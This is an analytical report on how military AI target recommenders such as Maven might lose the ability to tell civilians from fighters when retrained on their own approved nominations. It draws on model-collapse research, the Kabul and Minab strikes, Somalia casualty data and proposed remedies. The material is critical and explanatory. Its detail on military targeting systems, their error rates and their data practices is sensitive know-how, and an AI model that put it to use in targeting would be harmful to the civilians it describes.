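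Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the order of loss more directly, also with a generator. They trained a small language model of about half a billion parameters on 27,752 short biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They had the model write new biographies, trained it on those and repeated this for five rounds. In one version the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in another it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

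After each round, the model had to choose a person's profession from two related options, such as nurse and physician. Proskurina and colleagues measured how unequally it recognised men and women within the same profession, using an index based on squared differences. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Stage | Gender gap, continued biographies | MMLU | Gender gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
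|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any biographies | 10.3 | 44.4 | 10.3 | 44.4 |
| After human-written biographies | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| Round 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| Round 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| Round 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

With continued biographies, the gap grew by 2.7 points in the first round while the exam score barely changed. This matches the prediction that damage to groups comes before the general decline. Proskurina and colleagues call it "fairness collapse" and suggest using it as an early warning.

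These results call for caution, partly because the gap had already grown by 2.9 points when the model trained on human-written biographies, before it trained on any of its own text. In another version, where every round restarted from the same model, the gap moved between 14.2 and 18.3 without a clear trend, so a rise of two or three points could partly be chance. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training data. Text from a model's predecessor may simply be easier for it to predict than human text, so the improvement is not good evidence that general quality held up.

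The order also depended on when it was measured. With whole biographies, the gap had almost returned to its starting size by round five. By then the model scored no better than chance on a four-option exam, and it recognised professions less reliably for everyone. An army that watched only for a widening gap could then conclude that the problem had gone away.

The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, which strengthened associations already in the data. Rarity alone does not explain this pattern either, because neither men nor women are rare. A male nurse is harder to classify because his gender suggests "professor", much as the baker's calls suggest "fighter".

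### Hidden subgroups and self-labelled examples

Classifiers can fail on a subgroup without any retraining. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, and 0.77 for those without one.

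About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain, so the model had evidently learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. It did worst on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. The serious harm of missing them did not make the model more accurate on them, because nothing in the training reflected that harm.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four likely causes of such hidden gaps: few examples, poor labels, subtle visual differences and misleading cues such as the drain. The baker's calls to soldiers are the misleading cue here, and a model could rely on them no matter how many bakers it had seen.

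Work on self-labelling separates rarity from difficulty more clearly. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) studies models that assign a class to every pixel in an image and learn partly from their own labels. It tests two ways of adjusting how confident the model must be in a label before learning from it. One favours classes the model has learned poorly, and the other favours classes it predicts less often than the human-labelled data would suggest.

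The model found 76–77% of the pixels belonging to rare classes with either adjustment alone, and 86% with both. If the poorly learned classes had been the same as the underpredicted ones, combining the adjustments should have added much less. Because this result is about classifiers, it is more relevant to target recommenders than the experiments with bags and biographies are.

A model's own labels are also least reliable for cases close to the boundary. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), a classifier of sky photographs learned from its own labels only when its confidence reached 95%. Of those labels, 95–98% were correct, and the labels it rejected were much less accurate. But the confident labels added little, because most were for images the model already classified well. An army that stored only high-scoring nominations would likewise learn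 little about people near the threshold.

Language models trained to treat the majority vote of their own answers as correct show a similar pattern. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority is wrong much more often on difficult questions, and training then makes the popular wrong answer even more common. These models are generators, but like a target recommender, they are trained on answers that can be right or wrong.

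Balancing the classes is one proposed remedy for majority bias. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) describes a face classifier that learns from equal numbers of faces it has labelled male and female, so that the larger class does not dominate. Balancing "target" and "not a target" records would not protect the baker if his record were in the wrong class.

A case can also be closer to the boundary on some days than on others. A fuel truck that is easy to distinguish from a missile launcher at noon may look like one in fog. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven, the US military's targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and may no longer hold, but conditions plausibly affect any system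 that relies on images.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

Real targeting errors can show which of the three properties the victims had, even if no retrained model was involved. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. US Central Command first said it had stopped an imminent attack by the local branch of Islamic State. On 17 September, after an investigation by the *New York Times*, Central Command acknowledged that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, including up to seven children.

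Analysts had intelligence that the attackers might use a white Corolla, and they followed Ahmadi's for about eight hours. He stopped at places they considered suspicious and helped load containers they took for explosives. The *New York Times* reported that the containers held water. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

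The white Corolla that drew attention to Ahmadi is a very common car in Kabul. He was in danger because his car, route and cargo all resembled what the analysts expected of an attacker. This supports the view that a civilian's resemblance to a target matters more than rarity among civilians, although a single case cannot establish a general pattern.

The August 2021 drone strike in Kabul does not support the claim about retraining. Sami Said's public findings describe people misreading surveillance footage and do not attribute the strike to a model trained on earlier approvals. The closest connection is hypothetical. Officials maintained for 19 days that the strike had hit a legitimate target, so a system retrained on approved strikes during that time would have learned the wrong label.

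### The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles struck a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The school had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

Reported death tolls differ. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* cites Iranian state media, which counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, and Amnesty International, which counted 156 people killed, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Iranian authorities told the *New York Times* at least 175 people had died.

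Most accounts trace the strike to an outdated record. Straight Arrow News reports that satellite images showed the school inside the military compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings.

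An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*. The database therefore still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

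In March 2026, sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the Minab school strike on the people who analyse intelligence and build target lists. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had also found an over-reliance on AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

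These accounts are compatible, because the record was wrong before any software used it and some staff then trusted the software to catch the mistake. Zee News adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school on its own. CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders, who they said approved some targets despite warnings that the records were outdated.

Most of this comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times reported that officials intended to hold it until at least after the November elections.

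The school was a look-alike only in the database, where its entry matched that of a naval building. In current images, its painted walls and football pitch made it look like a school. A model that learned from the database entry could not have told the two apart, but one with recent images might have done so easily, even if its training data included few schools on former military land.

None of these accounts mentions a model retrained on earlier approvals. Minab shows that a wrong "target" label can survive for years, and through several reviews, without any learning system. So if investigators found a similar error in a target recommender's training data, they would have to check whether the label was wrong from the start or whether the model's own nominations had produced it.

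### Which look-alikes would go first

Premise 4 is right that some civilian look-alikes are especially vulnerable, but rarity is only part of the reason. The first distinction lost would probably be between real targets and the civilians whom the system already nominates and for whom the file holds few correct records. The model already mistakes these civilians for targets, and each wrong approval makes that error harder to correct.

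People just below the threshold who share features with those the analysts wrongly approve would be next. Civilians who look nothing like fighters would mostly be safe, however rare they are, unless an occasional large error such as a mistranslation affected them.

This order assumes that the army stores its analysts' rulings and that the analysts miss too many errors for retraining to correct the system. If the army instead labels as civilians all the people it did not nominate, the fighters who resemble civilians could be the first to disappear from the nominations.

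The evidence for this order is indirect. The arithmetic supports it, and the work on self-labelling and hidden subgroups is consistent with it, but none of these experiments retrained a classifier on human approvals and recorded which distinctions it lost first. The evidence that group differences would worsen before general accuracy fell is even weaker, because it comes mainly from a small language model whose gender gap fluctuated from round to round.

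## What is known about retraining in real targeting systems

Premise 2 is that armies retrain target recommenders on nominations their staff have approved. The harm this does depends on how often they retrain, whether they store rejections, and whether they keep the original data.

Below, a fact is "documented" if a named official or developer has described it publicly, and "reported" if it depends on a journalist's account. It is "unknown" if none of the accounts discussed here settles it, although someone may have published the answer elsewhere.

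### Updating Maven in the field

The clearest evidence of retraining comes from the first deployments of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. Allen (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that people labelled more than 150,000 images one by one for the first training sets. The team hoped to have a million labelled by the end of January 2018.

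Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes a December 2017 trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. The software drew boxes around people, cars and buildings in video from a small drone. It correctly identified about 60% of objects after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, explained that the area had more scrub, fewer buildings or different animals than the model's training footage.

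Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd gave a similar account the following spring. He said the team had updated the algorithm about six times in five days early in its deployment to Africa, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018). He may have been describing the same week that Shanahan described, or a second deployment. Floyd also mentioned a "Train AI" button in the software, and said that anyone who fields an imperfect model knows on day one that they will retrain it.

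There is therefore a documented case of a fielded military model being retrained about once a day. At that pace, the four rounds in the constructed example with the bakers would take less than a week.

The retraining also seems to have helped, since the share of wrong identifications fell by half, but *Government Executive* doesn't explain how the team measured this. If the analysts who supplied the correct answers had started from the software's own boxes, the 80% figure could be too high. The figure of about 60% that Bloomberg published in 2024 doesn't show that Maven later got worse, because the two figures probably come from different tests.

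### Correcting a box and approving a target

The 2017 version of Maven was an object detector, and its analysts gave it different feedback from that in premise 2. Government Executive reports that when the software mislabeled an object, the analyst corrected it, which helped it learn. A correction gives the next model both a rejection and the right answer. The analyst could usually see that answer in the picture. Anyone looking at the screen can tell that a truck has been wrongly labeled "building", but no one can tell from a drone video whether the driver is a baker or a courier.

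Allen makes much the same distinction. He considered the stakes relatively low while the software only counted cars, but noted that drone footage can also help determine whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. The published accounts of retraining from 2017 and 2018 concern the first task, so they are good evidence that the US military can retrain quickly but weak evidence that it retrains on approvals of targets.

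Even for object detection, it is unclear whether analysts corrected only the boxes they were shown or also added boxes around objects the software had missed. If they only corrected boxes, the feedback on every frame would have left out the missed objects. Allen adds that most of the sensor data disappeared without anyone looking at it, so that data produced no labels.

The plan to expand the training set from 150,000 images to a million suggests that the team kept its old images as it added new ones. But a quick update in the field might not have used them all. If analysts labelled 1,000 new images a day for eight days, those 8,000 images would make up 5% of a combined training set of 158,000, but all of a training set built only from local footage. Training on local footage alone would probably have been the fastest way to adapt the model to the scrub, but also the most likely to make it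 worse at recognising anything missing from that footage.

Floyd wanted staff to be able to add and remove algorithms from different sources, including some that soldiers would write. Swapping models in this way breaks the chain in which each model learns from its predecessor. It does not remove errors from the stored labels, and a new contractor's model would learn those errors if it trained on the same labels. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, that Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 after protests and Palantir took over. It is not known what happened to the labels.

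### Maven in 2026

Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines drone video with radar, satellite images and text. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises an interview in which she says more than 179 data feeds now flow into the system. She also says it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

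These figures describe capacity, and the summary does not define what it means to process a target. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day at three minutes each, the time Christo's analyst had, would take 250 hours, which would require about 31 analysts working eight-hour shifts without a break. Reviewing 1,000 would require six or seven. To handle the higher number, the army could hire more reviewers, or the reviewers could spend less time on each target.

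Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them.

This is the most direct public account of the behaviour assumed in premise 3, but it is a second-hand report of one man's experience. A run of approvals does not by itself show that a reviewer is careless. If 95% of the nominations were correct, a perfect reviewer would accept three in a row 86% of the time, and 20 in a row 36% of the time. It is more worrying that he could not see the reasons, because a reviewer without them has little basis for rejecting a nomination. It is also unclear whether his click approved a target or only moved a detection to the next stage, where somebody else would examine it.

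Manson's account, as GZERO relays it, does not indicate that the clicks became training data, though the system could easily store them. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas's May 2026 report for CNN, describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The software identified possible targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider, which staff had previously done by hand across eight or nine systems. With the detection and the decision in one place, developers could pair them as *x* and *y* with little effort.

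Lyngaas also quotes retired General Michael Kurilla, who said that his successor at US Central Command was using the targeting system against Iran and "improving it every day". That could mean retraining, but it could equally mean new data feeds, faster procedures or better-trained staff.

"Maven" also refers to several components that need not be trained in the same way. Developers could retrain the object detectors every night and leave the language model unchanged for months. Albergotti reports that the US military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while people compile the lists of fixed targets over decades. Those lists could provide labels that do not come from a model, but they also contain errors, as the Minab strike showed.

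There is better evidence that users can reject the software's detections of civilians. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, a Palantir engineer says that the company's targeting software can search reports, photographs and social media for signs of civilians, and that users confirm or reject each detection. The system can then include the detections in its "collateral concern checks", which search a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing.

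Such a ruling can affect later decisions even without retraining. If an analyst wrongly rejects a sighting of children in a building, the next check of a nearby target might miss them. The magazine does not report whether the rulings also train the detector.

The evidence for Maven comes to this:

| Question | First deployments, 2017–18 | Maven Smart System, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers retrain it? | Documented for object detection | Unknown |
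| How often? | Documented: about six updates in the first five to eight days | Unknown |
| On which records? | Reported: images labelled by people, and analysts' corrections | Unknown |
| Do they store rejections? | Unknown, though a correction implies one | Documented that users can reject detections of civilians; unknown whether these train a model |
| Do they keep the original data? | Unknown; the team planned to enlarge its labelled set | Unknown |

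The evidence therefore supports one part of Premise 2 well, that the US military has retrained a model in use on feedback from its operators. The part the argument most needs, that approvals of targets serve as labels, remains an assumption. It is plausible because approvals take little effort to collect and already exist in digital form, while labels take specialists time to produce. But developers who know about feedback loops would have good reason to avoid training on approvals.

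### Labels from disputed strikes

An army could retrain its system on its own findings about what it hit instead of on approvals, but it would still have to decide how to label a disputed strike. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack in October 2019, during the American raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press.

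The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If developers had taken their labels from the first ruling, they would have had no reason to mark the vehicle as a mistake. If his account is right, a model trained on those labels would have learned that a car full of labourers on a road at night was a correct detection. There is no evidence that anybody used the case for training.

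The military sometimes cannot tell whether targeting software contributed to a death. Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, a Russian-language article, covers the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in an American air strike on the Iraqi town of al-Qaim in February 2024. An official said Maven had helped choose targets in that night's operation. The military later acknowledged the strike had probably killed him, but said it could not tell whether it had used AI for that strike. If no record connects a nomination to the attack that followed, developers can't use the attack's outcome to correct the nomination's label.

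### Israeli and Ukrainian practice

GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026) gives Manson's view of how quickly strikes followed the software's output and how much civilian harm commanders accepted. It does not cover intelligence officers' feedback, so on this evidence it is unknown whether that feedback improved the model in Israeli systems.

A technical description by someone who built such a system, such as a data scientist at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, would be much stronger evidence. Its wording would still matter, because "feedback" can mean several things. Officers might rule on each person the model proposes, and the developers might store those rulings as labels, as premise 2 describes. Officers might instead tell the developers that a feature is misleading or that the list is too long, and the developers could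 then drop the feature or raise the threshold. Any of these might improve the software, but only the stored rulings would create an approval loop.

Israeli developers might have come to depend on such rulings as the war went on. A *Washington Post* investigation, cited by Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that the Israeli military used AI tools to generate new targets after it had exhausted a list compiled over the years before the war. Such a list gives developers labels that don't depend on the current model's nominations. The longer the software proposes targets after the list runs out, the larger the share of new records that began as its own suggestions. Israel's military has responded that human analysts make the final decision on targets, but it's unclear whether those decisions are used to train any model.

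Drones in Ukraine film many of the attacks they carry out, and developers who trained a model on this footage could base some labels on the outcome of the attack instead of on an approval. If a vehicle burns and the ammunition inside it explodes, the video shows that it was carrying ammunition, whatever the operator believed beforehand. A bank gets similar feedback when it learns whether a borrower repaid a loan.

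Footage of results would still have two weaknesses as training data. It covers only the vehicles that somebody attacked, so the feedback remains one-sided. It also may show that the drone hit its target without showing that the target was lawful. A label that records only "destroyed" would treat a fuel truck the same as a missile launcher. The problem is worse for people, because footage of a man being killed seldom shows whether he was a fighter. Observed results could therefore correct a model that confuses tanks with tractors long before they corrected one that confuses civilians with fighters. This report does not establish which labels Ukrainian developers use or whether they keep records of targets their crews declined to attack.

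### Machine-written intelligence and synthetic images

In the approval loop, the model affects the labels, but the inputs come from the world. Two other practices would let models generate the inputs too, which is closer to model collapse in the strict sense.

The first is machine-written intelligence. Lyngaas reports that, according to people familiar with US operations, the language model Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets during the war with Iran. Suppose that such a model summarises a surveillance log in which the baker unloads bread at the base at six every morning and leaves within ten minutes, and it writes only that he visits the base daily. If developers later compute his features from the summary, they will lack the detail that distinguished him from a courier, even though nobody gave him a wrong label. If they then train the next language model on such summaries,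 it may learn to leave out details of this kind more often.

Machine-written text can also do harm without any retraining, if analysts mistake copies of one report for independent evidence. In the invented town, where 1% of adults are fighters, a report that triples the odds that a man is a fighter raises the probability from 1% to about 3% if it is counted once. If two machine-written summaries of the report enter the database and an analyst counts all three documents separately, the odds rise by a factor of 27 and the probability rises to about 21%, which is above the 15% threshold in the bakers example.

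A mark on every machine-written product would help with both problems, because developers could leave marked products out of the training data and analysts could trace them to their sources. The mark would have to survive when somebody pasted a paragraph into another report, and developers would have to filter on it. In the United States, the practice of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, would be especially relevant. It is not known whether machine-written intelligence has entered the training data of any target recommender.

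The second practice is training on synthetic images. Developers may have only a few photographs of a new missile launcher, but they can generate thousands of images of it from different angles. The risk of model collapse depends on what produces the images. A renderer draws them from a three-dimensional model and the laws of optics. It does not learn from its earlier output, so it does not randomly lose rare cases from one generation to the next. It can still omit the same things every time. For example, if nobody has built a three-dimensional model of a water tanker, adding more rendered images will not teach a classifier to tell a tanker from a launcher.

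The risk of model collapse in a learned image generator depends on what its successor trains on. If developers train each new generator on real photographs, its images are only one step removed from those photographs. If they train it on a collection that includes generated images, they reproduce the set-up of the model-collapse experiments, and launchers in fog or under netting might disappear from the images within a few rounds. Even then, the classifier may not get worse, as the earlier experiment with coloured digits showed. How often militaries use synthetic images for target recognition, and whether they reuse them in this way, is also unknown.

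### The Somalia study

In November 2026, Airwars and *The Intercept*, an American news site, published the first comparison of civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival in a war. According to Shabibi, who cites Manson's reporting, the military introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. How many strikes it contributed to there is not public. The study therefore compares all strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces in the two years before that date with all those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article, gives these figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

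| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. *The Intercept* notes that a system meant to find more targets faster would be expected to lead to more strikes. Such a system could cause more total deaths without becoming less accurate.

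The rise in harm per strike is less certain. The proportions imply about nine harmful strikes out of 64 and at least 31 out of 153. If strikes are independent and the true rate did not change, a gap this large would still appear roughly 30% of the time.

In March 2017, President Trump also reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). A retired brigadier general told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted had "changed dramatically". The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

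The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would better separate Maven's effect from that of the rule change, but it would use fewer strikes.

The counts are uncertain too. Airwars took over the Somalia records in spring 2019, late in the second period, and a nine-month review found considerably more reported civilian harm than previously known (Airwars 2020). The review also covered older strikes, but investigators may find fewer local reports of an attack years later than at the time. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so a tally of every suspected American strike may include strikes by other forces.

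On an archived page, *US Forces in Somalia*, Airwars puts civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions at 91 to 167, in 37 incidents. US forces had confirmed only five deaths, in five incidents. A model trained on the official findings would have learned that nearly all of these strikes hit only lawful targets.

Asked about the study, Palantir said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. *The Intercept* acknowledges that other factors contributed and that, with so little disclosed, drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". It also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reading of the limited data.

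The study measures what happened after the military introduced a system, but model collapse would develop over successive rounds of retraining, which the study does not test. To test for it, researchers would need to know which strikes began with a Maven nomination, when developers updated the model and on which labels, and whether the share of civilians among its nominations rose from one update to the next while the rules of engagement stayed the same.

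## Whether testing, strike outcomes or better data practice would stop the loss

Premise 5 is that nothing else restores the lost distinction, so one working remedy would refute it. The most obvious candidate is feedback from strikes, because an army might find out afterward whom it hit and correct the label.

### What the results of a strike can correct

NATO's targeting cycle ends with an assessment phase, in which staff measure the effects of an attack and recommend whether to do more. But Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, points out that most assessments focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim and rarely cover its effect on civilians. Citing research by Hathaway and Khan on American practice, he adds that the data are often incomplete and slow to collect, especially in hard-to-reach places.

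An assessment of a strike might record that a house collapsed and the man inside died. To correct a label, developers need to know whether he was a fighter, and pictures of the rubble will seldom show that.

An inquiry into civilian harm can supply that label, but it usually does so late. US Central Command took 19 days to acknowledge its mistake in Kabul, long enough for 19 retraining rounds at the daily pace of Maven's first deployment. More than seven months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not published its report. Inquiries also confirm few cases. In Somalia, US forces confirmed civilian deaths in five incidents, while Airwars counted 37.

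For everyone else, the label depends on what the army assumes. In the invented town, an analyst with a 50% catch rate approved 179 people, 80 of them fighters and 99 civilians. Suppose the army kills them all and counts the dead as fighters unless an inquiry finds otherwise. If inquiries identify one in seven of the civilians as civilians, roughly the Somali proportion, the army will record 165 fighters and 14 civilians. It would then calculate an error rate of 8% from its records, when the true rate was 55%.

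The army could instead leave unresolved cases out of the training data. This would avoid the false labels, but the data would then include only the kinds of case that people had managed to resolve.

Inquiries work like a second reviewer who sees only what the first one missed. If the analyst catches a share *c* of the wrong nominations and inquiries later correct a share *q* of the rest, the share of errors that stays in the file is

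(1 − *c*)(1 − *q*).

In the constructed example with the bakers, the system stops nominating them only if the share of wrong nominations that are approved and never corrected falls below 15%. If an analyst catches 30% of the wrong nominations, inquiries would have to correct more than 79% of the wrong approvals. If the analyst catches 69%, the rate estimated for the West Point cadets, inquiries would have to correct more than half. The Somali figures are far below both thresholds, although an army could do better in territory that it controls.

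A correction also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Kwik describes a hypothetical case in which drones mistake a local clothing pattern for a threat and kill civilians in several platoons' areas. Each commander sees one or two deaths and may treat them as isolated accidents. The common cause becomes visible only when someone collects the reports, and the drones stay in use for a month. A target recommender would have the same problem if separate units investigated their own strikes and nobody passed the findings to its developers.

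### Testing a model on its own approvals

Developers could test a new model for the damage before releasing it. The easiest test set to obtain is the army's own file, but it would mislead them, as the example of the invented town shows.

Suppose the test consists of the 179 approved nominations, all labelled "target". The old model nominated all of these people, so it scores 100%. A perfect model would nominate only the 80 fighters and score 45%, so developers who trusted this test would reject it.

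Adding the 99 rejections makes the test fairer, but the perfect model still scores no better than the old one. The old model nominated all 278 people, so it matches the analyst's decisions on the 179 she approved. The perfect model matches her decisions on the 80 fighters she approved and the 99 civilians she rejected, which is also 179, so both models score 64%. In general, the perfect model scores higher only if the analyst catches more than half of the wrong nominations.

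The same problem occurred in the experiments by Wyllie and colleagues, where classifiers that were getting worse scored nearly 100% against their predecessors' answers. Even correct labels would not be enough if developers looked only at a general accuracy measure, which stayed stable in the hospital study while false positives rose.

### How many look-alikes a test needs

A useful test must include cases that resemble targets but that people have identified as civilian without relying on the system. One way to get them would be to set aside some cases for analysts to decide without seeing the system's scores.

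Suppose the current model wrongly nominates 5% of look-alikes and retraining raises this to 10%. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (its significance level). If they test each model on a different group of look-alikes, the standard formula for the size of each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

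where *p*₁ is 5%, *p*₂ is 10% and *p* is their average. This gives about 435 verified look-alikes per round.

Finding look-alikes at random would mean checking a very large number of people. If they are 0.5% of the people in an audit, as in the invented town, the army would have to check 87,000 people to find 435. The whole town has only 10,000 adults, 50 of them look-alikes.

The first of two ways to reduce the work is to search by features before verifying anyone. In the hypothetical city of a million, 29,800 people fit the fighters' profile and 66% of them are civilians, so checking about 655 of them would yield 435 look-alikes. This works only for kinds of look-alike that somebody has already thought of. An army that knows about bakers can search for their features, but a group it has never considered would turn up only in a random audit.

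The second is to run both models on the same people. If the new model repeats all the old model's errors and adds new ones, about 155 look-alikes are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. Once the army has verified them, the software can score them again after every update with little extra work, even if the team retrains daily. The set would need regular renewal, because civilians change their habits too, and if developers tuned their models to it, its results would overstate the models' accuracy.

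A slow decline is harder to detect. If each round uses a separate group of look-alikes, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 of them per round. Developers who compared each model only with the previous one could therefore miss five small steps that together doubled the error rate. It would help to also compare each new model with the first one.

If a large army knew which groups to test, it could afford enough testing to expose the loss, but the testing would not correct the labels.

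### What the repairs would do

The baker example allows a rough comparison of repairs. As before, 20 of the 100 original records are wrong, the system nominates 50 more bakers per round, and the analyst catches 30% of the errors.

| What the army does | Score after four rounds | Score in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Stores approvals only | 67% | 100% |
| Stores rejections too | 53% | 70% |
| Also counts each original record ten times | 28% | 70% |
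| Stores rejections and adds 50 other verified bakers per round | 32% | 35% |
| Trains on no nominations, or freezes the model | 20% | 20% |
| Establishes the true status of all 50 nominees | 13% | 13%, after one round |
| Corrects the 20 wrong labels before the first round | 0% | 0% |

*Keeping and weighting the original data* weakens self-labelling, as the theorems on accumulation suggest for average error. But the original records here already contain the mistake, so even a very large weight would only hold the score near 20%. Keeping the original data also does nothing about one-sided feedback, because it adds no information about people the system passed over. Storage is cheap, but old records slow the model's response when the enemy changes.

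*Storing rejections* works better if the army also records the analyst's reason. She might reject a man because he is a baker, because an attack would kill his neighbours, or because the evidence is thin. If all three rejections were stored as "not a target", the model would learn to treat some fighters as civilians. Choosing a reason might take ten seconds, which adds up to about 14 hours of work a day at 5,000 nominations, the daily capacity Manson reported for Maven.

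*Marking records by origin* lets developers separate the model's own answers from independent evidence, though it does not change any label. A useful mark would show which version of the model made the nomination, whether the analyst saw the score, and what other evidence she used. The Pentagon has a comparable rule for software code and tests, which does not cover target records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, Pentagon developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified and record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

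Sampling below the threshold is the only repair here that ends one-sided feedback. If the army checks a random selection of the people the system passed over, everyone has a known chance of review. Developers can then correct for how rarely each kind of person is reviewed, which is impossible with a fixed threshold alone. In the invented town, 20 of the 9,722 people below the threshold are fighters. In a random sample of 500, each person represents about 19 people below the threshold, and the sample has about a 35% chance of containing no fighters.

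The sample would still supply hundreds of verified civilians. Collecting it would also mean investigating people whom the army has no reason to suspect, which would burden both them and the analysts. It would not help the bakers, who are above the threshold.

*Discarding suspect labels* stops self-labelling but loses data. If an army dropped every flagged record, as in the hospital simulations, it would have no approvals left to train on. It could instead keep the approvals that rest on evidence from outside the system, but its training data would then over-represent targets that are easy to confirm, such as ammunition trucks, and under-represent people.

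The last two rows of the table show the best results, and both depend on somebody finding out what the bakers do. Adding other verified bakers is much less efficient, because the army would need about 217 of them to end the nominations after one round. It could get the same result by properly checking the 50 people it is considering attacking.

### A frozen model and a changing enemy

Freezing a model means leaving it unchanged after release. Later approvals cannot affect a frozen model, so freezing breaks every loop that runs through retraining. Kwik notes that freezing also makes testing simpler and the model's behaviour more predictable.

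The objection to freezing a model is that it becomes outdated. Kwik compares military software with spam filters, which developers keep updating because spammers keep changing their methods. A military enemy has even stronger reasons to adapt.

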